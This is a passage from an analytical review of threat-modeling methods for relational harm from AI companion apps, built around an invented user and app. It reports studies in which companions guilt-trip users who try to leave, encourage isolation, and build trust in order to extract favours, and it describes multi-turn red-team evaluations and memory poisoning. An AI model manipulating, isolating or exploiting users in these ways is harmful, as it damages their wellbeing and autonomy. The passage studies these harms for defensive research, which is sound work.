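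They chose 30 of these for closer study: the ten with the most reviews, ten at random from the rest of the top 10 percent, and ten at random from the remaining 90 percent. The sample favors popular apps but includes some obscure ones. Brigham and colleagues warn that their counts don't represent the whole market.

In December 2025, one researcher carried out a "walkthrough" of each app, a method that covers signing up, everyday use and leaving. The researcher looked through the menus, created a companion if the app allowed it, and sent nine messages taken from real chatbot conversations. In the first seven, the user greets the companion, asks to be friends, asks for a compliment, asks about its taste in films, asks for something sexy, and then asks what it is and whether it is human. In the last two, the user mentions feeling unwell and being depressed. Afterwards the researcher tried to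 delete the chat, the companion and the account.

#### What they found

The table lists the five categories in the threat model, with one example of each from the walkthroughs or the apps' policies. The first four are application-level threats, and the last is a user-level threat.

| Category | Risks identified | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and sharing sensitive data | Exposure of highly sensitive data; privacy violations that users don't expect; linked exposure of biometric data and identity documents | The policies of 11 apps warn users about putting personal information in chats |
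| Anthropomorphism | A potential dark pattern | Two apps plead with users who try to leave a chat |
| Engagement mechanisms | A potential dark pattern | Twelve apps have levels that users can reach, for example by chatting more |
| Sexual media and interactions | Unwanted exposure to sexual content | One app tried to send explicit content after the greeting |
| Using a real person's likeness | Violations of privacy and consent; stolen labor; misrepresentation and misinformation; fake intimate images | Fifteen apps let users upload a picture to represent the companion |

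The findings on likeness are the clearest. Five apps could both reproduce a real person's appearance from a photo and generate revealing or explicit images. Brigham and colleagues consider these apps the most dangerous for people who never agreed to be depicted. For legal and ethical reasons, they did not test whether the apps would produce such images of real people. The harm can be complete as soon as someone makes an image, so a security team could analyze it much like a theft.

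The categories closest to Marta's case are anthropomorphism and engagement mechanisms. One of the apps that pleaded with users suggested that leaving would be "cruel" to the companion. When the researcher tried to delete an account on Replika, the companion appeared with its arms crossed beside the words "Is this the end?" Other apps sent notifications that looked like personal messages, and one presented its subscription ads as if they came from the companion. These resemble the tactics of the growth manager in "Sell by guilt", although a researcher can't tell from a walkthrough whether anyone at the companies planned them.

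Some apps also reward people directly for staying. On three, users earned virtual currency for time spent in the app, and one gave a "gem" for every five minutes. Hollis does nothing so obvious. It has no gems or levels and never pleads, so a reviewer who compared it with these apps might consider it fairly harmless.

One finding does concern the passage of time. Fourteen apps displayed a notice about AI during the walkthrough, but nine of them put it at the top of the chat, where new messages soon pushed it out of view. Only two kept a notice visible throughout. A user who had exchanged thousands of messages would be much less likely to see the notice than someone on her first day. Brigham and colleagues suggest that researchers test whether a permanent notice would work.

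#### What nine messages can show

Marta sends about 20 messages on an ordinary evening in her first week, so the nine-message script is shorter than one of her early conversations. A researcher who tried it on Hollis would see that the app has a memory and sells subscriptions, and would get a notification after staying away long enough. But the script would not reach the free limit of 50 messages, and the app would have almost nothing in memory to mention. The test would also miss the skipped dinners, because the researcher is using a made-up name and has no Thursday dinners.

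A walkthrough can therefore show that an app has features that might encourage dependence. But dependence is a change in a person, so to detect it a researcher would need to know how that person lived before and after using the app. The same notification might bring one user back for five minutes and lead another to give up an evening with friends. This is why Brigham and colleagues call the designs "potential" dark patterns and ask for research into how these designs affect people over time.

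Brigham and colleagues support their concern with other studies, including a randomized trial with 981 participants in which heavier use went along with worse loneliness and dependence. This result is a reason to investigate features that increase use, but it doesn't show that gems or crossed arms cause dependence. They also cite research in which users reported less loneliness and better wellbeing. They distinguish companion apps from stalking software, whose main purpose is to harm someone.

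The method has other limits. Apps may respond differently to different users, some features were available only to paying customers, and the walkthroughs took place just before California's new law on companion chatbots took effect. The script deliberately omitted self-harm and suicide, so the apps' lack of any special response to the message about depression is not evidence of how they would handle a crisis.

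#### What they left out

Brigham and colleagues excluded general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, although they acknowledge that some people use them for companionship. They argue that these chatbots need a separate study because users probably expect different things from them and use them differently. This is a reasonable way to limit the project, but a threat model that begins with apps advertised as companions would not cover someone who starts by asking a chatbot for help with emails and ends up confiding in it every night.

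The published threat models also covered only what an ordinary user can see. They included no tests of the security of the companies' servers or the weaknesses of the language models, and they left to future work how such weaknesses interact with emotional manipulation and persistent relationships.

The false memory from the STRIDE analysis of Hollis shows why that interaction matters. If an intruder got the model to store a quarrel between Marta and her sister that never happened, the Hollis character could bring it up sympathetically for weeks, and Marta might begin to avoid her sister. In a program that answers questions about vacation days, a false entry might produce one wrong answer. A security tester would find the false entry and a walkthrough would find the memory feature, but neither would discover their combined effect on Marta.

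### ATHENA and the order of events

Brigham and colleagues describe features but don't put their effects in order. ATHENA, Guillory and colleagues' kill chain for AI companions, does give an order, but it includes no observations. A defender who interrupts one stage should be able to prevent the later ones. The table lists the six stages and what one could learn about each from a short walkthrough.

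| Stage | What happens | What a walkthrough could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The AI becomes part of someone's routine, learns their patterns and obtains permissions | The questions and permission requests at sign-up |
| Trust | The person comes to believe the AI because it is accurate, remembers things and seems to care | Friendly language and a memory feature, but not whether anyone trusts them |
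| Hook | A reward such as affection, support or status gives the person a reason to stay | The rewards on offer, but not how much they mean to a user |
| Entice or enrage | The AI strengthens the person's feelings until they become part of their identity | Very little |
| Normalize | The person accepts the AI's view of what is normal or right, often against other people's advice | Very little |
| Actions | The person does something in the outside world, such as buying, voting or protesting | Offers to buy something, but not what users go on to do |

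The walkthroughs therefore provide some evidence about how the first three stages could begin and almost none about the last three. To test the whole chain, researchers would have to follow the same people for months and record when each stage started. They would also need a way to recognize the stages. According to ATHENA, a companion that remembers a birthday is building trust, but good friends build trust in the same way, and Guillory and colleagues give no measure of when trust has become a "hook".

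It can still suggest where to intervene. Guillory and colleagues recommend that companies limit persistent memory by default, label any commercial nudging, and assess the emotional risk before changing a companion's personality or availability. Limiting memory would interrupt the trust stage. At Hollis, it would also make the notifications less personal and so easier to ignore. The company could limit memory without deciding whether it has an adversary, though Marta might become just as attached to a character that forgot more.

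The last stage is the hardest to apply because a kill chain normally ends in an action that somebody wants. Guillory and colleagues give examples of things a person does, often to someone else's advantage. Marta mainly stops doing things, so a defender has no final event to prevent.

One of their own scenarios doesn't fit well either. Sam, an invented user, has talked to a companion for six months when the company discontinues it. He learns that an engineer deleted its database to comply with a privacy law, and goes to the engineer's home in what the news later calls "grief-fueled violence". The violence followed from his attachment to the companion and its sudden removal, so an analyst looking for someone who steered him toward it would not find one.

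## Whether relational harm needs an attacker

A security analyst who reads about Marta will want to know who is doing this to her. Suppose in a later version of Hollis she types "good night" at eleven, the character replies that it has one more thing to tell her, and she stays for another ten minutes. That reply could have at least five causes, and the methods from the earlier sections treat them differently.

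| Source of the reply | STRIDE | Abuse and misuse cases | HARMS | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outside criminal breaks into her account and plants a memory that keeps her talking until the character can recommend an investment | Spoofing and tampering | An abuse case with every field filled in | Access and infiltration | An unsafe reply with an adversary as the cause |
| Another user, such as a partner who knows her password, plants the memory | Spoofing, though she may have given him the password | An abuse case with the partner as actor | Manipulation and tampering | The same unsafe reply with a different adversary |
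| The provider adds the line to the character's instructions | Nothing, because the staff have permission | An abuse case, if someone meant to exploit her | Manipulation, if the team rewrites the question to cover the product | An unsafe reply that follows from a staff decision |
| The model picked up the phrase from dialogue in its training data | Nothing, unless someone tampered with the data | A misuse case, if the team counts software as a misuser | As for the provider | An unsafe reply by the chat service |
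| Nobody chose it: an automatic test keeps whichever goodbye brings the most messages | Nothing | A misuse case with an inadvertent misuser | As for the provider | An unsafe reply caused by poor feedback |

Marta reads the same words and goes to bed equally late in all five cases. What an analyst finds with STRIDE depends on whether somebody broke a rule. With STPA, the analyst finds the same problem every time, and only the cause differs. The reply is therefore bad for her with or without an attacker, but looking for one might still help an analyst find the problem.

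### Romance scams

Romance scams are a relational harm with a clear attacker, so they are a good test of how much having an attacker helps threat modeling. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance baiting, in which scammers befriend someone by text for weeks or months and then steer the victim toward a fake cryptocurrency investment. They interviewed 5 victims and 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff made first contact with victims and built their trust. Senior specialists then took over and extracted the money.

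From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 insiders they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT daily, for example to translate messages or draft replies from the chat history. None described an LLM running a whole scam, and insiders said trafficked workers still cost less.

To test whether an LLM could win someone's trust, Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers text with two partners for a week. The volunteers believed both were human, but one was an LLM. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About 46% (roughly ten people) agreed when the LLM asked, and 18% (roughly four) agreed when the human did. The size of the gap is unreliable because the sample is tiny, the human partners had only six hours of training, and the two partners recommended different apps. But the trial shows that an LLM can befriend some people well enough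 to get a favor from them.

An abuse case suits this crime. The actor is a criminal syndicate that wants money, its resources include scripts and months of staff time, and the harm is clear once the victim pays. HARMS would also work, because scammers show victims fake profits, which are false evidence and belong under manipulation. STRIDE helps less. It would cover scammers who open accounts with identity papers bought from other people, but the character they play is often invented, and the victim really is talking to whoever controls the account.

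Even here, the person typing may not be the one who wants the harm. Most of the low-level workers in the interviews had survived trafficking, and workers faced violence if they missed their quotas. An analyst who considered only what the sender wanted might list "avoid punishment" as the objective and miss the organization's goal, which is the reason for the affectionate messages.

The harm also may not be visible in the messages, even when there is an attacker. Gressel and colleagues ran commercial content filters on simulated scams. One filter caught nearly all the tax scams, which rely on threats and urgency, but none of the filters correctly identified the romance scams, because each message looked friendly.

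A security method can do more if it follows the whole conversation. In *PreScam*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) adapted the kill chain to scams that develop over several messages. They extracted 11,573 conversations from 177,989 reports to the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organization. They divided each conversation into initial contact, engagement and "termination", the stage in which the scammer tries to get money, passwords or something else of value.

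They then tested whether software could predict if the next turn would begin the last stage. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, a program that used only the number of turns so far scored 78. A small language model trained on the scam data scored 83. Four general-purpose LLMs without that training scored between 63 and 70, worse than counting turns. Newer LLMs may do better, but being able to recognize manipulation is evidently not enough to determine how far it has progressed.

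The scam kill chain depends on a final stage that software can detect. If the Hollis team used it, the obvious final stage would be Marta paying for a subscription in week four. The team would then stop watching about three weeks before she skips her first dinner.

### Providers that don't want users to leave

On a companion app, the provider is the most plausible adversary, because it controls the character and usually earns more when people stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* provides the most detailed evidence, starting with whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all. Across three sets of conversations, 11% to 23% of the conversations in each set included a farewell, and the share passed half in some of the longest chats. An app can therefore often tell when someone is about to leave.

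The researchers then tested six popular apps. An LLM played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and said goodbye. They did this 200 times on each app and classified the replies to the goodbyes by hand. The reply was manipulative 59% of the time on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five apps. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

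In an experiment to measure the effect, 1,161 American adults chatted with a purpose-built companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Each received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, and could then leave or keep chatting. The table combines the results of the app test and the experiment. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

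| Tactic | What the reply does | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average messages sent after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts the chatbot | 21% | 0.93 |
| Pressure to respond | Presses the user with questions | 20% | 1.46 |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something worth staying for | 16% | 3.60 |
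| Restraint | Describes holding the user back | 13% | 1.59 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% | Not tested |
| Neutral goodbye | Wishes the user well | None | 0.23 |

The largest effect the paper reports, up to 14 times more engagement, refers to the number of messages participants sent after a hint like the one Hollis gave Marta. They sent three or four messages instead of almost none and stayed for about 98 seconds instead of 16. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra engagement. About three-quarters of the participants who wrote again after a manipulative reply repeated that they were leaving.

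In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after a 5-minute chat as after a 15-minute one, so it seems to rely more on ordinary curiosity than on attachment. The study is good evidence of manipulation but weaker evidence of relational harm, because the participants had only just started using the chatbot. Nobody has yet measured how getting such a reply every night for three months affects a user.

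In a third experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and then rated the fictional company that provided the app. Replies that implied hurt or restraint made them more inclined to quit the app, criticize it publicly and hold the company liable. The hint had no measurable effect on any of these, although people considered it more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. The most effective tactic was therefore also one of the safest for the company. An automatic test that measured only engagement and cancellations could select it without anyone deciding to manipulate users.

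The study doesn't establish whether anyone decided on these replies. They might come from developers' instructions or from the way a company trained or tuned its model, and the designers may not know how common they are. Flourish shows that a companion can let users leave, but one app isn't enough to tell whether its mission, its business model or something else explains the difference.

The way apps charge their users shows clearer signs of deliberate design. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) records a new user's experience on Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, from signing up to canceling a paid subscription. All five apps have their own virtual currency, which makes it harder for users to see how much real money they are spending. Three give users currency for opening the app each day, and three have levels for the "relationship" with a character.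 Linky and Paradot also reward users for turning on notifications. HiWaifu plays a full-screen video ad whenever someone opens a chat.

The character can be part of the sales pitch. Replika shows the companion in the background of its subscription screens. When the researchers said they would unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's character begged them not to go and said it would miss them.

Companies build virtual currencies deliberately, and these features are strong evidence that the companies intend to keep users and charge them, but not that they intend to isolate anyone. Rauh and colleagues observed only the first stage of use, in November 2025, so they can't say how the rewards affect someone after several months.

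### Other users and the model

Hollis users cannot contact each other, so another person can reach Marta through it only by getting into her account. Linky allows contact between users and also sends them many unprompted messages. Rauh and colleagues could not always tell whether a human or an AI character had written these messages. If a team used HARMS for human harassers and a separate list for harms from the product, neither the team nor the recipient would know which list covered a sexual message from Linky.

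Users might also affect each other without any contact. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that some people who received aggressive messages from Replika suspected "toxic users" had taught it to behave that way. If they were right, other users caused the harm without knowing the victims existed.

Zhang and colleagues mainly studied what the chatbot did. They collected 35,390 conversation excerpts that 10,149 Replika users had posted on Reddit between 2017 and 2023. Two researchers coded a random sample of 2,000, and OpenAI's GPT-4o coded the rest. The coding identified harmful behavior in 10,371 excerpts, or 29%. Harassment and violence made up about a third of the harmful cases. "Relational transgressions", which include disregard for the user's feelings, control, manipulation and infidelity, made up about a quarter. In one example of control, a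 user wondered whether to leave work early, and Replika said yes, because the user wanted to spend more time with it.

These figures don't measure how often companions behave badly, because people chose which conversations to post and the excerpts predate today's models. GPT-4o may also have overcounted harm, since the two researchers found it in only 23% of their sample. The study is more useful here for the four roles it assigns to the AI, although it gives no counts for them.

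| Role | Who starts the harmful behavior | What the AI does | Where responsibility may lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetrator | The AI | Carries it out, for example by insulting the user | The developers and the company |
| Instigator | The AI | Encourages the user to do it or makes it seem normal | The developers' design choices |
| Facilitator | The user | Takes part or offers help | The company, for lacking safeguards |
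| Enabler | The user | Approves of it or fails to discourage it | The company, for lacking safeguards |

Hollis comes closest to being an enabler, because Hollis sympathizes when Marta says she is too tired for dinner. But the role applies only when the user has started something harmful, such as self-harm, and staying home on a Thursday isn't harmful.

In every row, the people who made the product are ultimately responsible, so calling the model a perpetrator doesn't give the team a separate adversary to defend against. It also encourages the team to assume that a text generator has motives, a mistake Shostack warns about in the anthropomorphization prompt. As a figure of speech, it may be as useful as Alexander's icy weather, provided the team then asks who wrote the character's instructions and what they were trying to achieve.

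### Revenue on the list of threats

If the provider is the source of the harm, the Hollis team has to list its employer's goals as threats. One entry might be "The company wants more users to come back each day". But this is also the growth team's target, and the people who approve the list may be responsible for meeting it. A junior engineer would therefore need more courage to report the business model than to report a missing password check.

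The usual responses to a threat also mean something different when the harm is relational. Shostack lets a team accept a risk or transfer it. A company that accepts the risk that its servers may fail bears much of the loss itself, but if the Hollis company accepts the risk that users will lose their friends, the users bear the loss. Rauh and colleagues found that all five companies had tried to transfer risk. The companies' terms of service implied that users alone were responsible for how the service worked, including what the characters said and the users' own safety.

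Removing the risk would mean changing the target, which a product team usually can't do by itself. Bad publicity might persuade the managers, but the experiment with the fictional provider suggests that a subtle tactic would cause very little of it.

### Treating the company as an insider

Security specialists use the word "insider" for attackers who don't need to break in. Røstad defines an insider as a misuser who belongs to an authorized group, such as a system's users, its development team or an organization's employees. Her example is a disgruntled programmer who builds a secret entrance into the software, and her defenses include code audits and security testing. The growth manager from "Sell by guilt" would fit this definition.

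A whole company is harder to treat as an insider. Røstad's programmer works against an employer, who can audit the code and dismiss the culprit. Nobody inside the Hollis company can do that to the company itself. The team could get around this by treating Marta's social life, rather than the software, as the thing under attack. The company would then be an insider because she let it in. The defenses would have to include people the company doesn't control, such as a regulator or an outside auditor, or settings that only Marta can change.

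The main advantage is that an analyst can predict what an insider with a known goal will do next. Suppose the company bans goodbyes that make users feel guilty but keeps its target. Its next round of testing will probably favor hints and secrets, which kept people longer in the experiment and annoyed them less, so a list of forbidden phrases would always be one round of testing out of date.

But analysts who imagine a villain may look only for villainous behavior. They would notice a character that begs Marta to stay, but might miss a friendly question about whether she slept well. Staff who mean well may also resent being treated as the villain and stop cooperating.

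### Defining the threat by its effect

The team could instead ignore intent. Rauh and colleagues use an established definition of a dark pattern that applies "regardless of designer intent". Brigham and colleagues' application-level threats and the hazards in STPA also don't require a culprit. The Hollis team could write "users give up evenings with friends" without accusing a colleague, which would make it easier for a manager to approve the entry.

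Rauh and colleagues could usually agree on how to apply their definition. After discussion, the two annotators for each app still disagreed about roughly 6% of their observations, and about 12% in an open category for unfamiliar designs. Many of the disagreements were about degree, such as when an ordinary advertisement or reward becomes manipulative. Leaving intent out of the definition avoids disputes about motives, but annotators still have to judge how much is too much.

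The English offense of controlling or coercive behavior suggests a position between these two, because it covers effects the offender ought to have known about. If threat modeling used that test, the Hollis company would have to list any harm it could reasonably have discovered. Measuring only returning users would then be a finding against the company rather than an excuse.

Neither the scams nor the goodbyes suggest that relational harm needs someone who wishes the victim ill. But in both cases it helps to know whose goal the messages serve. The Hollis team left the objectives field of its abuse case empty because nobody wanted to isolate Marta. The team could have accurately written "more returning users" without implying that anyone meant harm, and then considered what a company with that goal would do to a lonely subscriber.

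### What would settle the question

The companies' records of the characters' instructions, the training data and the results of any tests on users could show where manipulative goodbyes come from. Without access to those records, researchers could run a publicly available model that a companion app uses, with and without a companion's instructions. If its replies included pleas to users only when it had the instructions, the provider would be the likely source. If they included pleas either way, researchers could compare versions of the model from before and after a company tuned it to increase engagement.

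An experiment with product teams could show whether analysts need to start with an attacker. Every team would get a description of the same companion app and several months of one user's history. Half the histories would involve a scammer, and the rest only a well-meaning company. Some teams would start by naming an attacker, some would treat the company as an insider, and some would start from losses. Judges who didn't know which method a team had used would compare its findings with harms that real users had suffered, including those that involved no malicious act. If the teams that started with an attacker did well only on the scam histories, the case for safety engineering would be much stronger. If they also noticed that someone like Marta had stopped seeing her friends, security teams could keep their usual starting point and add their own company to the list of possible threats.

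## Whether analysis of single interactions can reveal accumulated harm

Adding the company to the list of possible threats would do little to help the Hollis team if the team then reviewed the app one message at a time, because every reply Marta receives would pass. Simple arithmetic shows how a product can pass a check every day and still cause harm.

### A model of dependence

The following model is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose that a single number, d, stands for Marta's dependence on Hollis. It starts at zero, 2% of it fades from one day to the next, and each day of chatting adds an amount a:

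d(t) = 0.98 d(t−1) + a

An ordinary day adds 0.1 to d, and harm begins when d reaches 3. The company checks each day separately and steps in only if that day adds more than 0.2.

| Day | Added that day | Result of the daily check | Dependence (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | Pass | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.1 | Pass | 0.66 |
| 28 | 0.1 | Pass | 2.16 |
| 45 | 0.1 | Pass | 2.99 |
| 46 | 0.1 | Pass | 3.03 |
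| 84 | 0.1 | Pass | 4.08 |

No single day adds more than half of what the company allows, yet d passes 3 on day 46. That day falls in week seven, when Marta skips her first dinner, but the timing matches only because of the numbers chosen.

The company could tighten its daily limit, but a limit that kept d below 3 for good would forbid an ordinary day of chatting, even for someone who opens the app once a week. If every day adds the same amount, a, then d levels off at 50 times a, because the fading cancels out the gain. With an ordinary 0.1 every day, d levels off at 5. To keep it below 3, the company would have to hold a below 0.06.

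If Marta chatted only every other day, d would never rise much above 2.5. The same replies that harm her when she chats on consecutive days would then be harmless, and a reviewer who saw only the replies could not tell how often she chatted.

The result depends heavily on the rate of fading. If 4% faded each day instead of 2%, d would level off at 2.5 and Marta would never come to harm. The model proves that a daily check can fail, but not that this happens with real users.

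### What a notation has to express

To write down a case like this, an analyst needs a notation that can express four things:

1. A state that persists between runs. Marta's reliance on the app is still there the next morning.
2. Preconditions that earlier runs change. In the model, an ordinary day can complete the harm only if earlier days have already pushed d to about 2.96.
3. A count or a duration, such as 46 days.
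4. A threshold, such as d = 3.

A data flow diagram can show a persistent state only as stored data, so it can include Hollis's memory of Marta but not Marta's reliance on Hollis. It also has no symbols for the other three requirements. In *Security Threat Modeling*, Sion, Yskout and colleagues (2020) criticize data flow diagrams for representing security concepts, data, levels of abstraction and deployment poorly. Time isn't among their four complaints, which suggests that security specialists rarely find its absence a problem.

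Abuse cases are better at revealing accumulated harm because the analyst writes them in ordinary language. In one of McDermott and Fox's examples, a cash machine counts wrong PINs and keeps the customer's card after the third. But the count covers only a single transaction, after which the machine returns to its ready state.

One of McDermott and Fox's abuse cases also describes an attack that makes later attacks easier. The Script Kiddie breaks into the online laboratory, reads the exercises and saves any that could serve as new attack tools. McDermott and Fox list this as a harm, but their format has no field that connects it to a later abuse case, so analysts have to know that history matters and write it into the text themselves.

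### Attack trees

An attack tree breaks an attacker's goal down into simpler steps. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021) gives the example of an attacker who wants a PIN code and can either steal a notebook or break the encryption. The lowest items, or leaves, are single actions such as smashing a window. Gates join the steps. An OR gate requires one of the steps below it, an AND gate requires all of them, and a sequential AND gate requires all of them in order. Each action can carry a cost, a duration or a probability, so an analyst can work out, for example, the cheapest attack.

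The sequential gate partly meets the second requirement, because it makes one step wait for another. Attack trees can also represent time, but this is normally the attacker's time. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (2015) describes an earlier extension that calculates the probability of a successful attack within a given period.

Repetition is harder to express in an attack tree. According to *On Validating Attack Trees with Attack Effects* (2022), Mauw and Oostdijk first gave attack trees a formal meaning by treating each attack as a multiset of actions. A multiset can contain the same item several times, so it could record 46 evenings of chatting, but the analyst would still have to draw 46 leaves, one for each evening.

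A later version drops even this possibility. *Attack time analysis in dynamic attack trees via integer linear programming* (2021) defines an attack as an ordinary set of actions plus the order in which they happen, so each action counts once. Two neighboring steps under a sequential gate cannot share an action, a restriction that, according to the paper, some people may not want. This definition makes sense for burglary, where a window only needs to be broken once, but it rules out a harm that consists of doing the same thing every evening.

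Treating dependence as a cost in an attack tree wouldn't solve this problem, because those costs only add up and never fade. If each evening added 0.1 and harm occurred when the total reached 3, the tree would predict harm on day 30 instead of day 46. For someone who chatted every other day, it would predict harm on day 59, although in the model the harm never occurs.

| Requirement | Data flow diagram | Abuse case | Attack tree |
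|---|---|---|---|
| A state that persists between runs | Only stored data | Only if the analyst thinks to write it down | Only which steps are complete |
| Preconditions that earlier runs change | No | Only if the analyst thinks to write it down | Partly, through the order of steps |
| A count or duration | No | The attacker's working time, or a count within one transaction | The time a step takes; repeats need extra leaves |
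| A threshold | No | In words, as the point where harm occurs | No, a gate needs either one step or all of them |

### A small extension

A new diagram could include symbols for all four requirements, but few teams would probably use it. *Contextualisation of Data Flow Diagrams for security analysis* (Faily, Scandariato and colleagues, 2020), which Shostack co-wrote, warns that enriching these diagrams endangers the simplicity that makes people adopt them. Sion and colleagues want a dedicated language for threat modeling, but they also discuss the trade-off with ease of adoption.

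The smallest change that would do is probably four extra lines in a written template. The misuse case "Displace friends" got stuck at step 5 because nothing in it could say how often the steps recur or when to stop them. The Hollis team could add these fields:

| New field | Entry for "Displace friends" |
|---|---|
| What carries over | How far the user relies on the app for company, and whether her friends still expect her |
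| What each run changes | She is more likely to answer the next notification and less likely to go to the next dinner; the effect fades if she stays away |
| How often it repeats | Daily, for up to twelve weeks |
| When to act | After a set number of canceled plans, or when daily use has doubled |

The last line resembles a constraint the team derived with STPA, which also lets analysts include earlier actions in the context of an unsafe one. The new fields would prompt a team that uses misuse cases to do the same without a second method.

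They would also allow a better rule than a fixed daily limit. In the model, the company could let Marta chat without restriction until d passed 2.5, on day 35, and from then on encourage her to take every other day off. This would keep d below 3. But Hollis can't observe d, only rough signs of it such as the number of messages.

### Late failures in simulated conversations

Researchers have begun to test companion chatbots over whole conversations, usually with an LLM playing the user. *CompanionSafe* includes a test with 1,300 situations, each combining a user's background, a suitable companion character and a recent event. The LLM playing the user has instructions to press for a particular kind of harmful behavior, such as control or manipulation. The LLM playing the companion receives no information about the test.

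The researchers tested ten models on every situation, using separate conversations of one, three, five and seven turns. Another LLM judged whether the companion had shown the harmful behavior. Its judgments agreed closely with those of human annotators on a sample of 390 conversations.

| Length of conversation | Average share judged unsafe | Safest model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | Least safe model at seven turns (Qwen3-32B) |
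|---|---|---|---|
| 1 turn | 9.8% | 1.2% | 23.0% |
| 3 turns | 19.7% | 3.5% | 40.5% |
| 5 turns | 25.1% | 5.1% | 51.3% |
| 7 turns | 28.1% | 5.4% | 57.9% |

In the unsafe seven-turn conversations, only 16% of first failures came in the companion's first reply, and 44% came after the third. A single-message test would have missed most of these failures.

The rise could come entirely from longer conversations having more replies that could fail, so it does not show that replies become more dangerous as a conversation goes on. If each reply independently had a 9.8% chance of being unsafe, about 51% of seven-turn conversations would contain at least one unsafe reply, which is well above the measured figure. The unsafe share also depended on which LLM played the user, ranging from 5% to 19% in a smaller comparison.

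A late failure is also different from an accumulated harm. If a companion gives the user an order in its sixth reply, a reviewer who reads only that reply can still object to it. *CompanionSafe* counts a conversation as unsafe only if particular replies show the harmful behavior, so Marta's conversations would probably count as safe however long they lasted. The project also trained a filter on the unsafe conversations, cutting each one off at the first offending reply, but Marta's history has no such reply.

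In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested a real product, Replika. They created nine invented users with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, an eating disorder or the beliefs of the "incel" community, an often misogynistic online subculture of men without partners. A clinical psychologist chose the descriptions of these users. An LLM playing each user first got acquainted with Replika over 40 exchanges, because companion apps often treat new accounts differently, and then worked through sensitive scenarios of up to 15 turns each.

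The result was 1,674 exchanges, each a message and a reply, across 25 scenarios. An LLM classified 15.2% of Replika's replies as harmful and 90.9% as supportive or mirroring what the user had said. Most of the harm came from supporting users when support was inappropriate. When users said they intended to do something risky, 71.8% of the supportive replies were harmful.

In the scenario closest to Marta's case, a depressed user gradually withdraws from other people. Replika's replies were harmful 46.9% of the time, including "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." Replika apparently handled obvious emergencies better, since none of its replies counted as harmful when users spoke openly of active suicidal thoughts.

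The exact percentages are uncertain. The classifier matched human labels for 86.8% of 250 exchanges that the researchers checked, but since only about 15% of replies were harmful, a program that labeled every reply harmless would have been right about 85% of the time. On Character.AI, the same procedure produced 1,586 exchanges and a higher share of harmful replies, 35.7%.

Those figures show that a companion can repeatedly support the wrong thing, and in the model each day adds more of that support. They are rates per reply, though, so they don't show how harm builds up.

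### Simulated users who change

In *TherapyProbe*, Chandra, Navneet and Zhang (2026) tested three open-source mental health chatbots, looking for conversations that go wrong even though the replies seem acceptable. When asked directly about suicide in a single message, the chatbots gave suitable crisis resources 92%, 88% and 85% of the time.

For the longer test, an LLM played a patient whose distress, trust and willingness to confide were numbers between 0 and 1. A dismissive reply raised distress and lowered trust, and an empathic one did the opposite. At each turn the patient could make one of six moves, such as seeking validation or revealing a crisis. A search program explored many possible conversations and favored moves that had led to failures.

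The search found 67 distinct ways in which the conversations failed.

| Type of failure | What happens | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Validation spiral | The chatbot keeps affirming negative thoughts without offering another view | 19 |
| Crisis escalation failure | It misses indirect signs of a crisis | 15 |
| Empathy fatigue | Its sympathy becomes mechanical | 12 |
| Boundary erosion | It encourages too much intimacy or dependence | 9 |
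| Harmful guidance | It gives risky advice | 6 |
| Alliance rupture | Small misunderstandings wear away trust | 6 |

The validation spiral is the best match for accumulated harm. A user says everything feels hopeless, the chatbot calls the feeling understandable, and the user confides something worse. After 12 to 15 turns of this, the user is more hopeless than at the start. Chandra and colleagues argue that each reply looks appropriate on its own, but their published example is less clear-cut. By the fifth turn, the user says everyone would be better off without them, and a reply that merely sympathized would probably alarm a clinician who read only that exchange.

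The program was searching for failures, so the 67 it found don't show how often failures occur. One of the patient's six moves was to express more distress, so the search itself may have produced some of the growing hopelessness. The test is better evidence about the chatbots, which kept sympathizing while the patient got worse. Three mental health practitioners independently judged the transcripts of this pattern concerning.

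The longest of these simulations, in *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested six models with simulated users aged 3 to 29. Each of the 432 trials lasted 30 simulated days, with up to seven turns a day. Each user had traits such as separation anxiety, again expressed as numbers from 0 to 1. At the end of each day, an LLM adjusted the traits by no more than 0.2 and carried them over to the next day, which gives the simulation the persistent state that the notations lack.

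Another LLM scored each day from 0 (high risk) to 4 (excellent). Shen and colleagues calculated the share of trials whose running average was at least as high as their first-day score. By day 30 that share had fallen to between 37.5% and 55.6%, depending on the model. Most of the decline happened in the first 20 days, so they conclude that a stable estimate takes about 140 turns.

This is weaker evidence of deterioration than it seems. Even if the scores fluctuated around a constant level, roughly half of the trials would end up below their first-day score, and the curve would flatten in the same way. The average scores are more informative. For users aged 19 to 29, the models averaged 2.06 on "social bridging", which concerns reconnecting users with people offline. A score of 2 means a reply violates nothing but is vague or evasive. Hollis's sympathetic reply about the dinner would probably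 score about the same.

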